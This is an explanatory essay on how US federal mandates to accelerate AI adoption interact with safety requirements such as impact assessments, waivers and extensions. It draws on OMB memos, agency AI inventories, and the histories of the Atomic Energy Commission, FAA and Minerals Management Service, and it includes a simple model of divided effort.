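# How mandates to accelerate AI adoption interact with safety requirements in the same policy

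## Adoption mandates, safety requirements and the clauses that settle conflicts

Governments, armed forces and companies now instruct their own staff to use artificial intelligence (AI) more, and to start sooner. Many policies with this instruction also set conditions, such as testing the system first, studying whom it might harm, giving people a way to appeal, and switching it off if it fails. A team can meet both demands if it finishes the checks before launch, but they conflict if the launch date arrives first or the tool is already running with the checks incomplete. Someone then has to choose between them, and policies often contain clauses on who may do so and on what grounds.

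A hypothetical US benefits agency uses a program that scores incoming disability claims and moves some of them to the front of the queue. The agency has been told to speed up its use of AI, but it must also complete an AI impact assessment by 3 April 2026. The assessment is a written study of the tool's purpose, data, expected benefits and likely effects on people. On the morning of the deadline, the assessment is half finished, staff rely on the ranking, and claimants are waiting. The agency needs to know whether it may keep using the tool.

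The Social Security Administration (2024) lists Quick Disability Determinations in its AI inventory, the yearly public list of what an agency uses AI for. In this process, a predictive model picks out new applications that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, so that staff can take them first. In 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agency spending and management, issued a memo on agencies' use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to "accelerate and scale AI adoption" and gave them 365 days to put safeguards around high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes that AI used for decisions on benefit claims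 is high-impact. Agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, according to Government Executive (2026).

An *adoption mandate* is an instruction to use AI more or sooner. A *safety requirement* is a condition that an AI use must meet before or during deployment, such as testing, review or a right of appeal. Either can be hard, with a number, date or consequence attached, or soft, stating only what the organisation hopes for. One document can contain both kinds. Vought's deadline for safeguards is hard, because an agency that misses it must "safely discontinue" the AI. The duty to offer people an appeal is softer, because it applies only "when appropriate", which gives the agency considerable discretion. Agencies also had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, and the larger ones had 180 days to publish an AI strategy, but no agency has to reach a set number of AI uses.

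In the benefits office, a hard safety requirement conflicts with a soft adoption mandate, so on paper the requirement should prevail. Whether it does depends on enforcement, because a deadline that nobody enforces works much like an aspiration. When OMB was preparing an earlier version of these rules, some commenters asked it to make approval of agency budgets depend on compliance. OMB (2024) replied that it had several other ways to oversee agencies and did not consider the link necessary.

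### Orders, memos and statutes

How firmly a rule binds also depends on who issued it. Congress passes statutes, while the President issues executive orders. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) describes these orders as written directives that rest on an accepted, inherent presidential power, since neither the Constitution nor any statute grants a general authority to issue them. A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a President undoes it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, Bill Clinton in 1993, George W. Bush in 2001 and Barack Obama in 2009 each reversed the existing rule on what federal contractors must tell employees about joining unions.

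OMB memos turn these general commands into tasks for particular officials. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-journal article, calls them "intermediate instruments" that convert high-level principles into structures and procedures. They are also easy to replace, whereas undoing a statute takes a new act of Congress or a court ruling. In March 2024, Shalanda Young, Vought's predecessor, issued a memo that set the first government-wide deadline for AI safeguards. Vought rescinded it about a year later with one sentence in his own memo.

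The AI inventory shows the difference. It began with an executive order in the last days of the first Trump administration, and Congress later wrote it into statute. The trade outlet FedScoop reported that the second Trump administration changed the process but kept its main features. Congress also required OMB, in the AI in Government Act of 2020, to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI, but OMB has met that requirement with two memos that have different priorities.

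Vought's memo has a further weakness for the public, because a footnote limits its reach to the agencies and it creates no rights or duties for members of the public. A claimant at the back of the queue could not claim a right to a finished assessment under the memo alone, although ordinary rights of appeal against a benefit decision would remain.

A smaller example is President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey noted in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged. The Social Security Administration's web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* now offers an "SI compliance plan" under a memo about AI. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

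### Seven ways a conflict can end

In the benefits office example, the possible outcomes on 3 April differ in who decides, how much an outsider can learn, and which demand takes priority. The outcomes for US civilian agencies are as follows.

| Ending | Who decides | What the public can see | Which side yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| The use stops | The agency | A "retired" or changed entry in the inventory | Adoption |
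| The deadline moves (extension) | OMB, under the 2024 memo | Notice on a government website | Safety, for a time |
| The requirement is void for this tool (waiver) | The Chief AI Officer | A summary with reasons, or only a count if the agency withholds the use itself | Safety, in most cases |
| The use leaves the category (reclassification) | An agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | A summary with reasons | Safety if the new label is wrong, neither if it is right |
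| The use becomes a trial (pilot exemption) | The Chief AI Officer | An inventory entry, often without details of safeguards | Safety, while the trial lasts |
| The requirement itself changes | OMB, the President or Congress | The new text | Whichever side the new text weakens |
| Nobody acts | No one on the record | Blank fields, or no inventory at all | Safety |

Agencies can stop an AI use without ending it permanently. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that after the April 2026 deadline, the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency has to list a retired use in only one more public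 inventory before dropping it.

An extension lets an agency keep using a tool while it works towards compliance, whereas postponing a launch until the assessment is complete delays adoption. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) allowed agencies to ask OMB for an extension of up to one year, without renewal, if they explained why they could not comply, how they were limiting the risk meanwhile and how they would reach full compliance. Martorana (2025), the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that OMB granted such requests "in select cases". Vought's memo has no equivalent clause.

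A waiver needs a written finding, based on a risk assessment of the particular system, that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground lets an official set aside a safeguard for the sake of safety, so it would be unfair to treat its use as a sacrifice of safety. The second puts the agency's operations ahead of the safeguard. Waivers appear to be rare. In April 2026 FedScoop found the Department of Energy almost alone in using one, to skip independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

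Reclassification depends on the words "principal basis". The benefits office could argue that its tool only sets the order of the queue and that a person decides every claim. That may be correct, but a claimant whom the model ranks low may wait longer, and a long wait for disability payments is a material effect. Some reclassifications look innocuous, such as the Department of Energy's decision that two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were not high-impact, but outsiders often have little to check them against. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, complained in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* that the health department's justifications were only two sentences long.

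The pilot exemption covers trials "of limited scale and duration", but Vought set no numerical limit on either. Where possible, people must be able to opt in or out, and the agency should still apply the safeguards "where practicable". OMB requires agencies to answer the inventory's questions about testing, impact assessment and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so a pilot can run without public answers to any of them. Pilots can also serve safety, and Young encouraged agencies to use closely monitored limited releases as the last stage of testing. A pilot is best judged by whether it ends and whether it produces a completed assessment.

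Waivers and pilots need approval from the Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for both promoting AI adoption and overseeing compliance with the safeguards. This kind of dual mandate, in which one body must both promote an activity and control its risks, has a long history outside AI.

Changing the requirement affects every tool at once, and no official has to sign for individual tools. If OMB had narrowed the high-impact category on 2 April, the benefits office could have become compliant without changing its tool or finishing its assessment. Inaction leaves even less of a record. FedScoop found that the Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had still not met all the requirements after the deadline. It also found that several departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had not posted updated inventories, which does not by itself prove that they lacked safeguards.

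### Telling which side yielded

We can tell which requirement gave way by comparing what the policy required on a given date with what was in use on that date. If the tool was running without the safeguard, the safety requirement gave way. If the agency switched the tool off or delayed its launch because the safeguard was missing, the adoption mandate gave way. If the safeguard was in place on time, neither did. In the benefits office, if the ranking was still live on the evening of 3 April without a finished assessment, the safety requirement gave way. A valid waiver makes that outcome lawful under the policy and shows who chose it, but doesn't change which requirement gave way.

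If someone rewrote the rules shortly before the date, the comparison has to use both the old and new text. Otherwise an organisation could pass by meeting weaker requirements. Reclassification is harder to judge. If it was correct, the requirement never applied and there was no conflict to settle, but an incorrect one means the adoption mandate overrode the safety requirement, even if no one described it that way. Telling the two apart requires knowing how staff use the output, which a public summary may not explain.

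Even careful use of the test leaves gaps in the evidence. Agencies report their own inventories. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file them, and the inventories omit AI in national security systems, so outsiders often cannot tell what happens in those areas. The test also measures conduct rather than harm, so a tool with no assessment may work well and one with a complete file may still treat people badly.

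### The cost of delay

Showing that a safety requirement gave way to an adoption mandate doesn't settle whether the choice was bad, because keeping a useful tool switched off also hurts people. Claims for veterans' benefits can take weeks or months, according to Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026), and the VA's AI strategy raises the prospect of delivering benefits in "minutes not months". In April 2025 a task-force leader at the National Academy of Social Insurance (2025) described a "historically high backlog" of people waiting for disability decisions, and in the same statement called for strong governance and continuous monitoring of any AI used to help.

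It is harder to say how much of the waiting AI could remove and how much of it safeguards cause. Social Security has since reported a 30% cut in its disability backlog, but its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, credited federal-state partnerships and a focus on efficiency as well as "smarter technology", so AI's share is unknown (Washington Examiner, *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*). At the VA, some of the trouble plainly has other sources. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, had made 43 recommendations since 2021 for improving the disability compensation programme, and the department had fully carried out 28 of them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* attributes slow adoption to staff shortages, a risk-averse culture, procurement and funding problems, and low public trust in AI. Cutting safeguards would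 do little about the staff shortages or funding problems and could reduce public trust further.

Still, some safeguards are unnecessary. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, from scheduling internal meetings to unlocking phones by face recognition, because a separate entry for each would be impractical. A safeguard can also be dangerous in the wrong place. Vought's memo gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, where waiting for human approval would defeat the purpose. The impact assessment must also cover the effects of "using or not using AI", so the benefits office's half-finished assessment should also state what claimants would lose if the agency turned the ranking off.

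## Agencies told to promote and to regulate the same industry, 1946 to 2011

Decades before agencies had Chief AI Officers, the US government gave whole agencies dual mandates to develop an industry, or earn money from it, and to protect the public from its hazards. Three of these mandates ended in reform: those of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which oversaw offshore drilling. Critics blamed each mandate for weak safety work, but the evidence is much stronger for the AEC than for the other two.

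### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for "assisting and fostering private research", but private companies could not build reactors to sell electricity until Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, attributes the change more to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead than to any energy shortage.

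The 1954 Act required the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in developing and using nuclear power for peaceful ends, a purpose that remains in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. It also required the AEC to write rules to protect people from radiation. The AEC was to encourage participation only "to the maximum extent consistent with" national defence and "the health and safety of the public", so on paper safety came first. But Congress left the AEC to judge how much proof of safety was enough, at a time when the agency was under heavy pressure to get reactors built.

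Much of that pressure came from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. In 1956 two of its members, Albert Gore and Chet Holifield, introduced a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants itself. The AEC wanted private companies to build the plants, and although the bill lost narrowly, the agency now had to show results. AEC officials also worried that regulation would scare those companies off. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill nuclear power before it got started.

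In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The design was far more complex than the light-water reactors in earlier applications. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". In June, with the application still under review, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a congressional hearing that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there. The AEC's staff recommended a permit. They were more hopeful than the panel because the company had agreed to run tests to answer the panel's questions.

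On 2 August the commissioners granted the construction permit by a recorded vote of three to one. They added the word "conditional", meaning that the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could get a licence to operate. Much like an extension, this moved the safety requirement from before construction to before operation. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Commissioner Harold Vance, who explained that waiting for reasonable assurance "might delay a very important program". He also thought it very likely that the company would resolve the open questions.

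Before the vote, the AEC had offered the Joint Committee a copy of the panel's report only in confidence and refused to give one to the governor of Michigan. After the AEC issued the permit, Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, had his staff study whether to split promotion and regulation between separate agencies. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. Instead, in 1957, Congress made the expert panel a statutory body, ordered publication of its reports on licence applications, and required public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

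The AEC's research spending is the other main evidence that promotion crowded out safety. By the late 1960s the agency's greatest safety concern was a core meltdown after a loss of cooling water. It had been planning a test reactor in Idaho to study such accidents since early in the decade, but the project was repeatedly delayed, partly because of weak management and a lack of funds. The AEC moved money from this and other safety research to its fast breeder programme, despite complaints from the expert panel and the regulatory staff. In small-scale tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water unexpectedly escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The tests were a poor guide to real plants because the test core was 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor. Even so, the AEC withheld the results from the Joint Committee while it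 hurried out interim standards.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill to break up the AEC, described the agency's regulatory division as "weak and undernourished". In 1969, regulation received $9 million of the $239 million budgeted for regulating and developing civilian reactors, or 3.8%. By 1974 its share had reached 14%, or $54 million of $386 million, and the division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff. These figures are weaker evidence of neglect than they appear, because building experimental reactors costs far more than reviewing designs, and regulation's share had more than tripled in the five years before Congress acted.

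Walker and Wellock wrote their history for the regulator that replaced the AEC, but they are fairly generous to the old agency, crediting it with "20 years of conscientious regulation". In their view, the AEC considered development more urgent than safety but not more important. Its officials found it easier to assume that someone would answer the safety questions than that someone would build the reactors.

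Public distrust and the energy crisis of 1973–74 led to the end of the AEC. President Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency partly because he hoped it would approve plants faster, so safety was not the only reason for the separation. In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress abolished the AEC and declared that separating its licensing and regulatory work from its other functions was in the public interest. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a new energy research agency opened on 19 January 1975.

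The NRC did mostly the same licensing work as the old regulatory division, but its commissioners had the final say and no reactor programme of their own to protect. The Senate Committee on Government Operations also wanted the NRC to have its own safety researchers. It expected the agency's operating budget to be $125.4 million for 1975, compared with $54.4 million for the regulatory division a year earlier. Most of the increase was apparently research money moved from elsewhere in the AEC, since the committee put the net cost of the reorganisation at only about $4 million a year.

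A regulator without promotional duties can still overlook a hazard. Separating regulation from promotion did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which melted about half of a reactor's core. The causes were mechanical failures and human errors, including the operators' decision to cut emergency cooling water to a trickle.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

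Congress changed the FAA's duties without breaking up the agency. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the FAA to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted "its development and safety", and made it responsible for "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics", according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*. Neither phrase put safety above growth, whereas the Atomic Energy Act had at least made public health a limit on promotion.

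The arrangement lasted until ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996 and critics blamed the FAA's divided mission. On 18 June Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to give the agency one primary mission, "safety and only safety", as a senator recalled in the Congressional Record. That autumn Congress passed an FAA reauthorisation act (1996) with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". Another senator argued in the Congressional Record that the FAA's fundamental mission was to keep aviation safe, not to build infrastructure for growing air travel.

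The evidence of crowding out is thinner here than for the AEC. The 1956 vote shows that the nuclear commissioners relaxed a safety rule to help industry, but a crash and a public outcry do not show that aviation officials did so for the airlines. The remedy was also milder, and some observers doubted that it had changed much. A PBS timeline, quoted in an online discussion titled *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back regarding "promoting aviation"*, described the 1996 law as only appearing to remove the dual mandate.

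The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, two decades after the reform, was a later test of whether changing the law was enough. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system acting on faulty data from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf under a long-standing system of delegation. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation criticised the resulting conflict of interest.

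The 1996 reform was not sufficient, but it is less clear whether some remnant of the old promotional duty contributed to the failure. An engineer paid by the manufacturer faces pressure to keep to the schedule regardless of the FAA's statutory mission, and an agency without the staff to check complex software will depend on the manufacturer even if safety is its only goal. In effect, delegation gave individual Boeing employees a dual mandate of their own, which Congress's change to the FAA's mission did not address.

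### The Minerals Management Service

The MMS came from a reorganisation inside the Department of the Interior. Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982 to expand offshore drilling, according to Grossman (2011). Danielle Brian, head of the watchdog group POGO, described its two conflicting missions in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*. One was to manage mineral resources on the Outer Continental Shelf, the seabed under federal control, and this included inspecting the rigs. The other was to collect and distribute the "bonuses, rents, and royalties" that companies paid for oil, gas and minerals from federal land and waters.

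Brian also noted that the government set up the MMS partly to give proper attention to royalty collection, which the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had neglected. But by his account, both royalty collection and inspections ended up "buried" inside the new agency.

A presidential commission investigated the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon rig and the huge oil spill it caused in the Gulf of Mexico. Its co-chairman Bob Graham said that the department's desire for revenue had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety as a priority", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. Graham also said that the industry had consistently outmatched its regulators, who lacked expertise, and the commission found that oversight had not kept up as companies took on riskier wells. The lack of expertise is a separate explanation from the desire for revenue, because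 an agency with no interest in revenue would still struggle to oversee deepwater drilling if its inspectors did not understand the equipment.

The government acted before the commission reported its findings. It broke up the MMS a month after the spill began, according to *Reform in Real Time* by Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar replaced the agency with a reorganised bureau, but Graham and his co-chairman William Reilly thought the separation too weak because all the bureau's divisions still reported to the same senior official. In October 2011 the department split the bureau in two, one part for leasing and the other for safety enforcement. Both stayed inside the department, so the separation was less complete than the one Congress had made for nuclear power.

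### A model of divided effort

The officials in these histories need not have been indifferent to safety. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed how people may neglect a task they value when an employer rewards another one. One of their aims was to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers would respond to bonuses. A bonus for only part of a job gives workers a reason to neglect the rest, so a fixed wage may do less harm.

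A much simplified version has one official who divides effort between adoption, *a*, and safety, *s*, and chooses the amounts that maximise

*b·a + m·s − c(a + s)*

Here *b* is the reward for each unit of measured adoption, and *m* is how much the official personally cares about each unit of safety work. The last term, *c*, is the cost of effort, which rises faster as total effort grows.

Suppose *b* = 2 and *m* = 1. Moving an hour from safety to adoption gains the official 2 and loses 1, while the cost stays the same because the total hours don't change. This is true of every hour, so the official does no safety work, despite caring about safety.

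Three obvious remedies are to lower the reward for adoption, to measure and reward safety, or to give responsibility for safety to somebody else. To compare them, let the cost be half the square of total effort.

| Change | Effort on adoption | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (*b* = 2, *m* = 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Lower the adoption reward to *b* = 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Measure safety and add a reward of 1 for it | Any share of 2 units | The remainder |
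| Give safety to a second official, also with *m* = 1 | 2 | 1 |

Lowering the reward to 0.5 goes too far, because adoption work stops altogether. At exactly *b* = 1, the official has no preference about how to split the effort and can follow instructions, which is close to the argument for a fixed wage. Rewarding safety achieves the same balance with more total effort, but only if safety is measured well. An official who earns credit for completed safety forms may fill out many of them without improving safety. Giving the safety work to a second official gets both tasks done, although nothing in the model makes the first official act on the second one's warnings.

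Congress used versions of all three remedies. It created the NRC to regulate nuclear safety separately from promotion. The 1996 aviation law tried to reduce the weight the FAA gave to promotion, although rewriting a statute does not remove pressure from manufacturers or politicians. The 1957 order to publish the nuclear panel's reports was a mild form of measurement, since it let outsiders see when the AEC went against its experts.

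Safety work disappears completely because the model treats the two kinds of effort as perfect substitutes, so only their sum affects the cost. If each task had its own cost, *a*²/2 and *s*²/2, the official would choose 2 units of adoption and 1 of safety, and a bigger adoption reward would not reduce safety. Intermediate cases add a term *k·a·s* to the separate costs, where *k* measures how strongly the tasks compete. Setting *k* = 1 gives the original model. At *k* = 0.25 the official does about 1.87 units of adoption and 0.53 of safety, and at *k* = 0.5 the official does no safety work.

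The tasks can also help each other, which makes *k* negative. Engineers might use the same test results to fix a product and to show that it is safe. At *k* = −0.25 the official does 2.4 units of adoption and 1.6 of safety, and raising the adoption reward increases both. The result also depends on the constant *m*, because an official who cares most about the first few checks would keep doing those even if the tasks were perfect substitutes.

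### When to separate the duties

Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, applied similar reasoning to government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), arguing that agencies "will systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure" when those goals conflict with others that are easier to measure. *When Goals Collide* (2008), a Government Executive article that reported on the paper before its publication, explains that an agency gets little reward for achieving a goal when there is little information about it. The AEC fits this argument well, because Congress could see whether a reactor was under construction, but nobody could count the accidents that a cautious review had prevented. The MMS's royalties were also easy to measure. Biber's argument applies only when the goals conflict, so it does not imply that every agency with several jobs will neglect the ones that are harder to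 measure.

Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) is the most direct work on whether dual mandates harm regulators. It combines a statistical analysis, a detailed case study of offshore drilling before the Gulf spill, and a formal model. According to a Cato Institute review, the book also discusses the Federal Reserve and Japan's nuclear safety agency, which had to both promote and oversee nuclear power.

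The statistical evidence partly supports the critics. Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that, across a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programmes performed worse. This appeared to be mainly because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies, such as helping a firm grow while penalising it for breaking rules. The comparison does not show that having more programmes caused the worse performance, because governments may give many programmes to agencies whose work is already difficult. But it suggests that which programmes an agency combines matters more than how many it has.

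Carrigan nevertheless opposes automatic separation, because dividing an agency can lead to neglected goals and poor coordination. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a formal model in which staff with competing missions are less sure which one has priority and perform worse, but the tasks behind those missions may also need coordination that would be harder across separate agencies. In this model, the need for coordination increases in the same situations where the confusion does the most damage. A reformer who considers only the confusion would therefore split agencies too often.

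The Federal Reserve is an example of an agency that might lose useful information if its roles were split. It supervises banks, sets monetary policy, and in a crisis lends to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. Carrigan reports that defenders of this arrangement say supervision gives the Fed information it needs for the other two jobs. Opponents point to the large banks that failed under its supervision. Both may be right, in which case the decision to split the roles depends on whether a separate supervisor could pass on the same information quickly enough.

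When senators planned the NRC, the AEC's laboratories and most of its reactor expertise were going to the new development agency. Without access to them, the NRC would have known less than the AEC had as a regulator. The Senate Committee on Government Operations therefore guaranteed the NRC's staff access to the development agency's information and facilities.

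## The first US federal deadline for AI safeguards, 2020 to 2024

In December 2020, a few weeks before leaving office, President Trump issued Executive Order 13960, which encouraged civilian agencies to use AI and set conditions on how they used it. The order made it US policy to "promote the innovation and use of AI, where appropriate" (Federal Register, 2020). It paired encouragement with conditions on the grounds that continued adoption would "depend significantly on public trust".

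Agencies had to follow nine principles when they built, bought or used AI. They were to look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", test their applications regularly, and keep a way to switch off any that performed badly. They also had to check whether the AI uses in their yearly inventories complied with the order. If a use did not comply, the agency had 120 days after finishing its inventory to plan how to fix or retire the tool.

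The duty to carry out the plan was weaker, because agencies only had to "strive" to do so within 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels". An agency short of staff could keep a faulty tool running without a waiver, an extension or anyone's permission. The order's encouragement to use AI was equally weak, with no numerical targets or deadlines. The order did not cover the military, the intelligence agencies, research, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

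### Two years of patchy compliance

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined how far the government had carried out this order, a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split the three texts into 45 separate instructions. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that each instruction had been carried out. Where an instruction was vague, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

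They could verify only about a quarter of the 45. The government had missed the deadline for seven, and for another 26 the public evidence was inconclusive. The paper's abstract gives a looser figure, "fewer than 40 percent", which Langevin (2026) repeats in *Who Governs Government AI?*.

They also looked for an inventory from each agency that the order might cover, checking the web address the government had specified, the agency's own site and a central government library, and running a general web search.

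| Agencies, counting sub-agencies separately | Number | Without a published inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Those with AI uses known from an earlier survey | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The last row is the most informative, because an agency without any AI might reasonably have thought it had nothing to publish. Some of the published inventories had obvious gaps. Customs and Border Protection had a public website and six privacy assessments about the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, but its parent department's inventory omitted the system. The housing department reported no AI, although the earlier survey had found some.

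Lawrence and her co-authors blamed a shortage of staff, expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. Nobody had told agencies whether a sub-agency should file separately, or whether an agency without AI had to say so. They also acknowledged that officials may have taken an order from an outgoing president less seriously. There is little sign that adoption crowded out safety, because the government also neglected its duties to promote AI. The federal personnel office, for example, missed a July 2022 deadline to create a job category for AI specialists.

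Publicity seems to have helped. At least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the researchers released their findings in December 2022, though some may have been about to do so anyway. The quality of the inventories remained poor, and GAO later recommended that 15 agencies add missing information and align their data with the guidance.

OMB was also late. Its memo under the AI in Government Act was due by October 2021, but Shalanda Young signed it on 28 March 2024, almost two and a half years after the deadline and five months after President Biden issued his own executive order on AI.

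### What Young's memo required

The memo covered both AI adoption and safety. On adoption, Young told agencies to remove "unnecessary and unhelpful barriers" to AI while "retaining and strengthening the guardrails". The larger agencies had 365 days to publish a strategy for doing this. She recommended that agencies give developers enough computing power and usable data, and that security officials prioritize reviewing generative AI. Chief AI Officers had to advocate AI's benefits "within their agency and to the public".

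The policy's adoption requirements set no target for the number of AI uses, but its safety requirements gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to put safeguards around their riskier AI "or else stop using the AI" until it complied. That deadline came nearly four months before the strategies were due.

Riskier AI fell into two categories. *Rights-impacting AI* was AI whose output served as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. *Safety-impacting AI* was AI whose output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Young listed 14 purposes she presumed to fall into each category. Both lists included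 medical diagnosis. The rights list also included predicting reoffending, screening job applicants and deciding who can get benefits, and the safety list also included controlling dams and the movement of vehicles.

The number of safeguards depended on the category. Safety-impacting AI needed nine, and rights-impacting AI needed the same nine plus six more.

| | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
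| Both categories | Impact assessment; test in realistic conditions; evaluation by someone outside the development team | Monitoring; risk review at least once a year; action on new risks; operator training; human oversight or a fail-safe; public notice |
| Rights-impacting AI only | Check for discrimination and reduce it; consultation with affected communities | Monitoring for discrimination; notice to people whom a decision harms; human reconsideration on appeal; a way to opt out |

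Some of these safeguards could end a project even when the agency had done all the paperwork. Agencies were not supposed to use an AI tool if the impact assessment found that its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, or if testing failed to show that it would deliver its expected benefits. Other safeguards were qualified. Agencies had to offer appeals and opt-outs, for example, only "where practicable".

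An agency that could not meet the deadline had two lawful ways to keep a tool running. One was a waiver from its own Chief AI Officer, who had to find in writing that the safeguard "would increase risks to safety or rights overall" or that applying it "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. The test for opt-outs was easier to meet, since "undue hardship on the agency" was enough. The "unacceptable impediment" wording was already in Young's memo, although Langevin treats that ground as a loosening by the second Trump administration.

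Agencies could also ask OMB for a non-renewable extension of up to one year, but they had to apply by 15 October 2024. Unlike a waiver, an extension left the duty in place and gave an office outside the agency control over the delay.

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) made the results unusually easy to follow. For each rights- or safety-impacting use, the agency had to report whether it had requested an extension, and to answer separate questions about the impact assessment, testing, independent evaluation, monitoring and other safeguards.

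By September, many agencies seemed unready. Each had to publish a plan for complying with the memo, but Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, found plans from only 31 of 50 agencies. Tobin-Miyaji, a fellow at the privacy advocacy group EPIC, complained that most were abstract and hardly any mentioned a specific AI tool. The Department of Energy's plan for applying the safeguards largely restated the requirement to apply them.

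### 206 extensions

The *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), on the federal Chief Information Officers Council's website, counted 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses on 16 December 2024. OMB had granted extensions for 206 of them, or 91%. These were the "select cases" that Martorana mentioned a month later.

In the same article she reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had an established way to appeal or opt out. These figures are compatible with the extensions because an agency needed extra time if a tool lacked even one safeguard. A hospital model with 14 of its 15 safeguards needed an extension just as a model with none did.

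Full compliance quickly becomes rare as the number of required safeguards grows. If an agency has a probability *p* of finishing each safeguard on time, and the safeguards are independent, the probability of finishing all *n* is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.85, a tool that needs nine safeguards has a 23% chance of full compliance, and a tool that needs fifteen has about a 9% chance, which happens to match the share of uses without an extension. The match is only an illustration, because real safeguards are not independent, and an agency that neglects one will often neglect others.

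Missing impact assessments and independent evaluations, the two best-known documents, can explain only some of the extensions. Based on the published percentages, at most 45 of the 227 uses lacked an impact assessment and at most 68 lacked an independent evaluation. Even if no use lacked both, that makes 113 uses, so at least 93 of the 206 with extensions had both documents by mid-December.

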